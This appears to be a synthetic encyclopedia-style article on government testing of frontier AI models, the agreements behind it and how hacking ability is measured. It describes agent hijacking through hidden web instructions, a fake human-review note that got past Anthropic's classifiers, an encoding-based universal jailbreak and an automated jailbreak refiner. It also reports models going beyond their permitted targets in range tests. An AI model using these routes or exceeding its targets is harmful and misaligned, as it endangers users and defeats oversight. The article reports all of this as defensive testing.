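# Government access to frontier AI models: testing, cybersecurity review and the effects on AI companies

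## What governments ask AI companies for

Government access to frontier AI models refers to arrangements that let public agencies test the most capable AI systems, use them, and influence who else may use them, often before the public can. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The term is relative, as the Center for American Progress observes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, so a model leaves the frontier once newer ones overtake it. A frontier model's provider is the company that develops it and offers it to others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead in the United States. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also develop frontier models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

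Four public bodies make most of the requests in the United States and Britain. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests models for the US Department of Commerce. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their providers. The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals intelligence agency, and since June 2026 its director has been responsible for deciding which models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) leads the coordination of national cyber policy across federal departments, according to the White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director*.

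### Why hacking ability changed the relationship

Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some of them, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider crash a machine, steal data or take control. Defenders look for vulnerabilities to repair them, while attackers look for them to write exploits, which are code that uses a vulnerability to break in. Both searches take the same skill, and until recently few people had it.

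In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine. Anthropic did not make the model generally available, but gave selected companies and software maintainers access for defensive work.

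The AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access and could check the claim. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the task, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The attack ran on a cyber range, a simulated network where attacks do no harm. The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result therefore supports only the conclusion that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. It remained unclear whether the model could break into a well-defended network.

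Governments also wanted early access to models because the models were improving quickly. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and reports that Mythos Preview then beat that trend. A later version of the same model finished the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts. An agency that waits for the public release, or tests a model only once, can easily end up with an outdated view of what the model can do.

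Governments also have several interests in the same skill. They defend their own networks, worry about hospitals and power grids, and spy on other countries by breaking into their systems. Representative Jim Himes told a security conference in May that it "would be insane" not to make sure the NSA had the most capable hacking tools, Defense One (2026) reported. By August the agency was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and assessing how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, officials told The New York Times, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

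### Testing, using, and choosing who else may use

Governments may ask for pre-release access, which lets them or other outsiders use a model before it goes on general sale, most often to test it. By May 2026, CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Evaluators report their findings, and the provider may change the product in response.

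Governments also ask to use the models, as well as to test them. "We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026. Defense One noted that this could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a version inside a government environment, or receiving one to test the security of classified networks. An agency that wants the model inside its own systems will often need integration support, meaning the provider's help in installing, adapting and running it there. Integration commits the provider's engineers for as long as the agency relies on the model, whereas a test may be over in weeks.

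One agency can have a powerful model for testing while other agencies have no access to it. In April 2026 the NSA and CAISI had Mythos Preview, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks, did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). OpenAI took a more uniform approach with GPT-5.4-Cyber, putting government applicants through the same vetting as commercial customers, a source told Axios for *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

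The most intrusive request concerns who else can use a model, and it affects companies that take no part in the negotiation. Providers often give a powerful new model to chosen organisations, called trusted partners, before the public, usually for defence. In spring 2026 the White House told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 companies to the Mythos programme, citing security and a shortage of computing power, as The Next Web reported in *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that talks about adding organisations were continuing, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

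Control over distribution stops working once an open-weight model is published, because anyone can download and run it and neither the provider nor a government can take it back. The White House nevertheless told developers in August that its voluntary testing programme would exclude open-weight models. At that time, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was promoting American open-source AI for worldwide use, as Nextgov reported in *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

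### Agreement, pressure and law

Most testing is voluntary. The provider and the government agree on terms such as confidentiality, and either may in principle withdraw. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, kept this approach. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access to "covered frontier models", defined as models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register (2026), rules out reading the framework as authority for compulsory licensing. According to an analysis in Just Security, the president had little choice, because a licensing scheme needs a statute and the order invoked none.

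Governments can issue orders that companies are legally required to obey. Ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to technology, to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The ban covered only foreign users, but it effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from the market, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Commerce used an existing power over exports. No American statute required Anthropic to submit its models for testing.

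Governments also pressure companies without a legal order. Later in June, ONCD and the White House science office asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). When OpenAI launched the model more widely in July, a White House official denied that the administration had cleared the launch, saying OpenAI had never needed permission.

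The Center for American Progress calls such a system "voluntary" in name only. It argues that Commerce's treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatens every other provider, so a polite request two weeks later was effectively an order. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. That early cooperation explains why OpenAI was already talking to the White House. It does not show whether the company could have refused at the end of June without repercussions, and the critics have the stronger case that it could not.

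The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. This gives officials a reason to press companies to join.

### The forms access can take

Providers use safeguards to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some are refusals trained into the model. Others are separate from it, such as monitoring of use and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. How much an outsider can learn depends on how many of these safeguards the provider removes and how much of the model's inner workings it lets the outsider examine. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out most of the steps in the table. The last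 step, a transfer of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), goes beyond the paper's scheme.

| Form of access | What the outsider can do | Main danger for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Send requests to the model and read its answers | Little beyond normal use |
| Queries with safeguards reduced | Do the same with refusals or classifiers switched off | A malicious tester gets help with real attacks |
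| Partial view of the inside ("grey-box") | See the probability of each possible next word, observe some internal activity, retrain the model on chosen data | The tester can work out details of the model's design |
| Full view of the inside ("white-box") | Read and alter all internal activity, retrain the model in any way | Reverse engineering, and at worst recovery of the weights |
| Copy of the weights | Run the model on the outsider's own computers | Loss of control if the copy leaks |

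Evaluators ask for models with reduced safeguards because a model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one. Somebody may later find a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards. According to NIST, developers "frequently" supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.

Seeing inside a model helps because queries only sample its behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, a tester who asks a hundred times has about a 90 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of missing it. A tester who can see the probability of each next word can multiply these probabilities to calculate how likely a particular answer is, however rare. Full access goes further, but in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed model. Full access need not involve handing over the weights,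 since the evaluator can work through an interface while the model stays on the provider's servers. Running a model on an agency's own isolated network, however, generally requires a copy there.

Access to documents and staff can matter as much as access to the model. If a model fails a dangerous task, its standing instructions may show whether it lacked the ability or was following a rule. Records of the company's own tests let evaluators check its public claims, and a list of known weaknesses helps them decide what to test. These documents would also be useful to a rival or a hacker. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that join the American framework to face more probing questions about model design, training data and the results of attacks they stage on their own systems. The most extensive form of access is an embedded assessment, in which outside reviewers work inside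 the company with access close to an employee's.

The time evaluators have with a model limits how much of this testing they can do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Executive Order 14409 provides for a similar period, up to 30 days (about 21 working days) before a model goes to other trusted partners, but as a maximum rather than a minimum. In 2025, AISI and the research organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

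### What a cybersecurity review examines

"Cybersecurity review" can refer to four separate inquiries, and a good result in one says little about the others.

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. The classified threshold in Executive Order 14409 concerns only capability.

Governments also ask to test whether a model's safeguards hold. Evaluators leave the safeguards on and try to break them. To support this testing, OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, with details of how the safeguards work and where they had failed before. Because this review tests safeguards rather than capability, a weaker model with careless safeguards may fail it while a very capable model passes.

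Reviewers can also examine the provider's security. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the provider's classifiers and monitoring, and can retrain it until it stops refusing requests. The same review has to cover the model's conduct, because a system that can break into networks might also break out of its test environment. In August 2026, Nextgov reported on new hacking incidents that underscored the risks of autonomous AI. Governments that collect sensitive details about many models also have to protect those details, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the collection could become a target.

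Finally, an agency that wants to use a model needs to know which files and systems the model can reach, where the agency's data goes, and what happens if the model makes a mistake or an intruder manipulates it. In May 2026 the administration was discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI before federal, state and local governments deployed it, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Agencies already apply general rules to online services. For example, GPT-5.6 reached federal customers in August, a month after its public release, through a service authorised under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud computing.

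### What a request changes inside a company

A company handles all of these requests through its provider governance, the rules, teams and decisions by which it develops, tests and releases a model. Staff have to prepare a version without safeguards, set up accounts that expire, decide which documents can be shared outside the company and answer the evaluators' questions. Charnock and colleagues point out that staff with the experience to do this may not have the time. Development also continues during the test, so customers may receive a different version from the one evaluators examined.

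The largest change is in who decides whether to release a model. In April 2026, Anthropic itself decided to hold back Mythos Preview and drew up the first list of partners. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that by late June it was sharing the names of prospective GPT-5.6 users with the government and receiving feedback on them. Its other customers waited in the meantime.

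## Testing agreements between the US government and AI companies

### From a duty to report to voluntary testing

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies to notify the government when they trained very large models, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. Companies also had to report how they protected these models and the results of their own safety tests. The order did not require them to let the government run its own tests, so the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after the order, needed their consent to test a model.

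In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that promised the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. Such memoranda are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

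President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and the reporting duties lapsed. Testing continued under the memoranda, which rested on the companies' consent. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new mandate still kept the voluntary agreements and the testing of models for dangers to national security. CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign models, including searching for backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to control a system.

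### What the agreements provide

NIST's announcements summarise the agreements but do not include their text, so the exact confidentiality terms are not public. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing or include every frontier developer. The extent of access is also partly uncertain. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that government researchers could see training data, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists training data in its account of what it shared.

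CAISI may test a model before and after release, and the provider decides what to do about the findings. NIST describes the results as "voluntary product improvements". Nothing in the announcements lets CAISI delay or block a release. If a provider launched a model against CAISI's advice, officials would have to use another power, such as the export controls the Commerce Department applied to Anthropic in June 2026.

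The lack of a veto probably helps the testers, because a company has less reason to hide a weakness from people who cannot stop its launch. But the arrangement works only as long as the company wants to fix what the testers find.

### Flaws that government testers found

The best-documented case is CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025. The product operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf, so anyone who takes control of it can act as the user. CAISI's experts received early access, which helped them understand how the system worked, and continued testing after the launch. They found two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which OpenAI describes in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

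At first the testers thought both flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections in the product. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have used it to remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach during that session, and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

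OpenAI's account suggests that CAISI found these flaws in the released product, after using the early access to study the design. CAISI might well have missed them under an agreement that ended on launch day. OpenAI could fix the flaws quickly partly because they were in the software around the model, where an engineer can close a hole in hours. A dangerous skill in the model itself is much harder to remove.

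CAISI and AISI also attacked Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. One weakness was that a false note claiming a human had already reviewed the exchange could get a request past the classifiers. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it patched this weakness.

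The testers developed a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works for many different harmful requests. It encoded the conversation so that the classifiers did not recognise it. Blocking that one encoding would have left similar ones open, so Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. The testers also built an automated system that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it worked universally. Anthropic was still using that result to strengthen its defences when it published its account.

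Anthropic does not say how long the repairs took, or which findings came from the American testers and which from the British. Both companies published their accounts on September 12, 2025, and had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success. The accounts are still good evidence that the testing found real problems, since they describe specific and rather embarrassing failures, but they are weaker evidence of how often testing finds such problems, because each company chose its own examples.

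### Early access to GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April 2026, after CAISI tested its ability to help with hacking and biological weapons. OpenAI gave CAISI a version representative of the model it planned to launch and another that refused fewer requests. For part of the hacking assessment, experts used the first version and switched to the second when they met a refusal.

OpenAI published the results in the model's system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks. GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on hacking puzzles and a vulnerability-finding test. The experts who worked directly with it saw only a "marginal" improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, on tasks such as finding flaws, exploiting them and choosing targets. In biology, CAISI worked with other government bodies on hypothetical scenarios in which the model might assist experts.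 CAISI found no broad increase in dangerous ability over a version of GPT-5 without refusals.

The system card devotes only a few sentences to each of CAISI's assessments and gives no scores, dates or task counts for them. OpenAI gave much more detail about its other outside testers. It printed success rates with margins of error for AISI, and reported that in tests by Irregular, a private security company, GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 long hacking scenarios, compared with 5 for GPT-5.4. Readers can use these figures to judge how much the model improved, but they cannot check CAISI's judgment of "marginal" in the same way. The card does not explain whether the government or OpenAI wanted the summary to be so short.

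OpenAI made the decision to release GPT-5.5. Under its own risk framework, it rated the model's hacking ability "High" but below "Critical", and an internal advisory group concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. The system card mentions no approval from CAISI. On May 5, OpenAI executive Chris Lehane drew attention on LinkedIn to the government's early access, as Rozen (2026) reported in *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said*. By then the model had been on sale for almost two weeks.

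OpenAI also began offering the federal government a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defend networks, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026). A limited preview began on May 7, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Agencies that used it were customers, and their access did not depend on the testing agreement.

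### The agreements of May 2026

On the day of Lehane's post, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. A spokesperson said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Axios called the announcement a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. The announcement came about a month after Anthropic revealed what Mythos Preview could do.

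The new agreements allow testing in classified environments, whereas Lutnick's 2025 statement had given CAISI the lead only on unclassified evaluations. Classified testing lets evaluators use secret information, such as details of real weapons or networks, that they could not include in an ordinary test. Specialists from across the government may take part, and they give feedback through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. However, classified results are harder to publish, or even to share with a company's own engineers.

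The count of more than 40 evaluations comes from the May announcement, where NIST gave it directly after a sentence that covered tests before release, assessments after release and other research. The number is therefore not a count of pre-release tests. NIST did not break it down by company or model, or say how many evaluations had led to a change in a product.

The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that by the afternoon of May 11 the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's general page. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described the removal as part of a "knife fight" over AI policy between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials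 who favoured the industry. Testing continued, and in June Anthropic said that CAISI had examined the safeguards of its new models and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to The Daily Signal.

### The order to stop publishing

Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9, 2026 that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed a week earlier. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could still evaluate models and share its findings inside the government.

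The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the newspaper that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contributed. Some officials disagreed with the new arrangement and thought the order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

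Members of both parties objected. In a letter, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd supported a leading role for the NSA on security risks, but argued that publishing findings helps outside researchers and companies. He cited CAISI's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. His office released the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

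In August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify the restrictions. Khanna (2026) also objected that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to study the subject and publish where appropriate. He was worried about the centre's leadership too, and wrote that the White House had reportedly ousted two directors. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always temporary.

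The administration's concern about misuse is reasonable where a report would show attackers how to get dangerous help from a model, but it does not explain the pattern of publication since June. In July, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop exploits. Officials were evidently willing to publish findings about hacking when the model was a foreign competitor's. NIST's news list also includes later work on another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, but no assessment of an American model since the pause.

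The Chinese models on the list are open-weight, so CAISI could download and test them without any agreement. The public can therefore read about these models but learns very little from the government about the ones CAISI tests under agreements. The list also includes an older pre-release test, conducted jointly with the British institute before CAISI took its present form, so confidential access does not rule out publication.

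CAISI has continued to publish guidance on methods. In November 2026 it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring "uplift", the extent to which a model improves what a person can do. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term the administration now uses for AI. CAISI is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but it still relies on voluntary agreements.

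### Effects inside the companies

Under the agreements, at least two companies now include government testing when they prepare a model. OpenAI gave CAISI special versions of GPT-5.5 before launch. Anthropic gave testers direct access to classifier scores, so they could immediately see whether a change to an attack had brought it closer to success. Anthropic's staff were also in daily contact with the testers at critical stages. The company says this sustained work uncovered more complex vulnerabilities than single evaluations would have.

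It is harder to judge whether the companies would have found the same flaws alone. Both run their own tests and pay outsiders to report problems. However, the attack on ChatGPT Agent required experts in conventional hacking and experts in AI to work together, and CAISI had put both on one team, so the government plausibly added something that OpenAI's usual testing lacked. There is no comparable evidence for Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI, since the May announcement gives no example of a flaw found at any of them.

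In each published case, the company agreed with the finding and fixed the flaw. Companies have good reason to publicise such cases and little reason to reveal that they rejected a warning or launched before a repair was ready. Without CAISI's own records, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any evaluation delayed a launch, or how often companies overruled the testers.

Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that powerful systems need consistent checks against public, interpretable safety benchmarks. Taylor, who now runs an AI company, is credited with establishing CAISI. Public benchmarks would let outsiders compare models and question the government's methods, but outsiders would learn how a company responded to a bad result only if CAISI or the company published the finding and the response together.

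## How a model's hacking ability is tested

Outsiders know little about how CAISI tests American models, but Britain's AISI describes its methods openly. AISI's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic's own tests of the model show how evaluators score hacking ability and how far others can rely on the scores.

### The steps of a test

Evaluators start by choosing tasks whose results they can check. For Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text called a "flag". A correct flag proves that the attack worked, so evaluators don't have to judge the model's explanation.

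AISI's full collection has 96 narrow tasks, which cover skills such as finding flaws, attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. The easiest need a technical background but little knowledge of security. Apprentice tasks correspond to one to three years in the field, practitioner tasks to three to ten, and expert tasks to more than ten. The 70 tasks that AISI uses for comparisons over time include only 8 at expert level, so one task can move the expert-level score by 12.5 percentage points.

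A language model by itself only produces text, so the evaluators then run it inside a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. They also try to remove obstacles unrelated to skill. A refusal would count as a failure, so when the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI repeated the attempt. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the hacking chapter in Anthropic's system card, the company's classifiers did not block exchanges with Mythos Preview, because only trusted defenders could use the model.

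Evaluators must also set the model's computing budget, usually in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Every command, result and line of reasoning uses tokens, so the budget limits how long the model can keep trying. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on easier puzzles, 50 million on harder ones and 100 million on a cyber range. A 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, cost roughly $85.

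Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. AISI therefore gave Mythos Preview an average of five attempts at each puzzle and ten at its corporate range, "The Last Ones". The model succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts at expert puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. On the range, AISI counted both complete attacks and individual steps. Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Opus 4.6 never finished but completed an average of 16 steps, progress that a count of complete attacks alone would not have shown.

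Scoring is harder when a model can succeed in a way the evaluators did not intend. In ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) with 869 known software flaws, a second AI model checks that each successful exploit used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. OpenAI found that the automatic grader in another benchmark, SEC-Bench Pro, could not reliably identify which flaw had caused a crash. The company added a further check and reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

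Finally, evaluators compare the model with people. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its narrow tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It uses these times to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability. In AISI's set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI's 20-hour figure for "The Last Ones" is also an estimate.

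The time a person needs for a task is a measure of its difficulty, and a model may finish much faster. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds on a reverse-engineering task that could take an expert about 12 hours. Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for a model, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly.

### What each kind of task leaves out

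Isolated puzzles are cheap to run and easy to score, but each tests only a few skills. A real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines, and an early mistake can cause later steps to fail.

Many puzzles are also too easy for current models. The system card for Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Opus 4.6, but the model solved all 35 of the puzzles that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of 40, with a single attempt at each. A perfect score shows that a model is at least as good as the test requires, but not how much better it is.

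Sceptics who think Anthropic exaggerated point out that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Equal scores are weak evidence of equal ability when both models are near the top of the scale. AISI's narrow collection has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Even with a tight budget, Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, so these tasks could hardly have revealed a large difference between the two.

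Tests on real software come closer to what defenders worry about. In CyberGym, the model receives a description of a known flaw and has one attempt to reproduce it. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 per cent, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. ExploitBench goes further and measures how much progress a model can make in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Anthropic gave its models three trials at each flaw, then sent the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them, which makes the company's own scores considerably more credible.

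Tests that use known flaws can overstate a model's hacking ability, because descriptions of those flaws may be in its training data. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench. OpenAI found that on one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by using a different historical flaw that it recalled. OpenAI thinks the model's score may be inflated for this reason, and it built a second version of the test using only flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff.

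Evaluators can avoid the problem by asking a model to find flaws that nobody knows about. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes FrontierCyber, a set of tests that the security company runs on ordinary commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no predefined route to success. But finding a flaw in one product is only part of attacking an organisation. The attacker must still reach a machine that runs the product, then move from there to something valuable.

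Cyber ranges test this longer sequence. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines on four connected networks, and the attack begins after the intruder has gained a foothold. AISI arranged the vulnerabilities so that a complete route existed. The range had no defenders, so AISI could not test whether the model could stay hidden.

A failure on a range can also be hard to interpret. Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it can attack industrial controls.

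Ranges carry their own risk because evaluators direct a capable model to attack targets. OpenAI disclosed that models from two companies went beyond the permitted targets in 19 instances during an AISI evaluation in July 2026. Two of those instances involved OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What ten attempts can show

A model that succeeds in three attempts out of ten can still be useful to an attacker, who often needs to succeed only once. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, that is about 3 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 97 per cent. On average, an attacker would need 1/*p* attempts, or a little over three. If each cost $85, as a full run did with Opus 4.6, a successful attack would cost about $280.

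However, an estimate of 0.3 for *p* is imprecise when it comes from only ten attempts. At the 95 per cent confidence level, 3 successes in 10 are consistent with any true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the true rate were 7 per cent, ten attempts would produce at least one success only about half the time.

The calculation also assumes that one failure has no effect on the next attempt. That assumption is reasonable on an unmonitored range that evaluators can restart. On a defended network, a failed attack may alert the security team, who can then close the route. The 97 per cent figure therefore applies best when the target is careless, or when a criminal tries the same attack on ten similar companies.

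A model is more likely to solve a challenge if it gets several attempts, so readers need to know how many attempts a score allows. "Pass@1" is the success rate of single attempts, while "pass@4" counts a challenge as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds. On SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7 per cent of challenges at pass@4. A model with a 25 per cent chance of solving each challenge on a single attempt would score about the same, since 1 − 0.75⁴ is 68 per cent. In Irregular's results for longer attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59 per cent.

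A model that fails a task on every attempt may still be able to do it some of the time. After *n* failures in a row, the highest true success rate *p* consistent with the results at 95 per cent confidence is given by (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. This is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ten failures are therefore consistent with a true success rate of up to about 30 per cent (the exact figure is 26 per cent). Ruling out a success rate above 1 per cent would take about 300 failures in a row, which would cost more than $25,000 at $85 per attempt.

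Small samples also make it hard to rank models. For example, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, while the first version completed it in 3. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37 per cent of the time. The stronger evidence of improvement is that the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

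Even one model's score can change between reports. AISI first gave Mythos Preview 73 per cent on expert tasks, then 68.6 per cent when it published its results for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts in that later report, and in 3 of 10 in the figures AISI published in May. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the expert tasks, but a lead of a few points on so few tasks does not show that it was better at hacking. On average both models completed about 22 steps of "The Last Ones", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

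### Scores since April

AISI has since built harder ranges with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls, and AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

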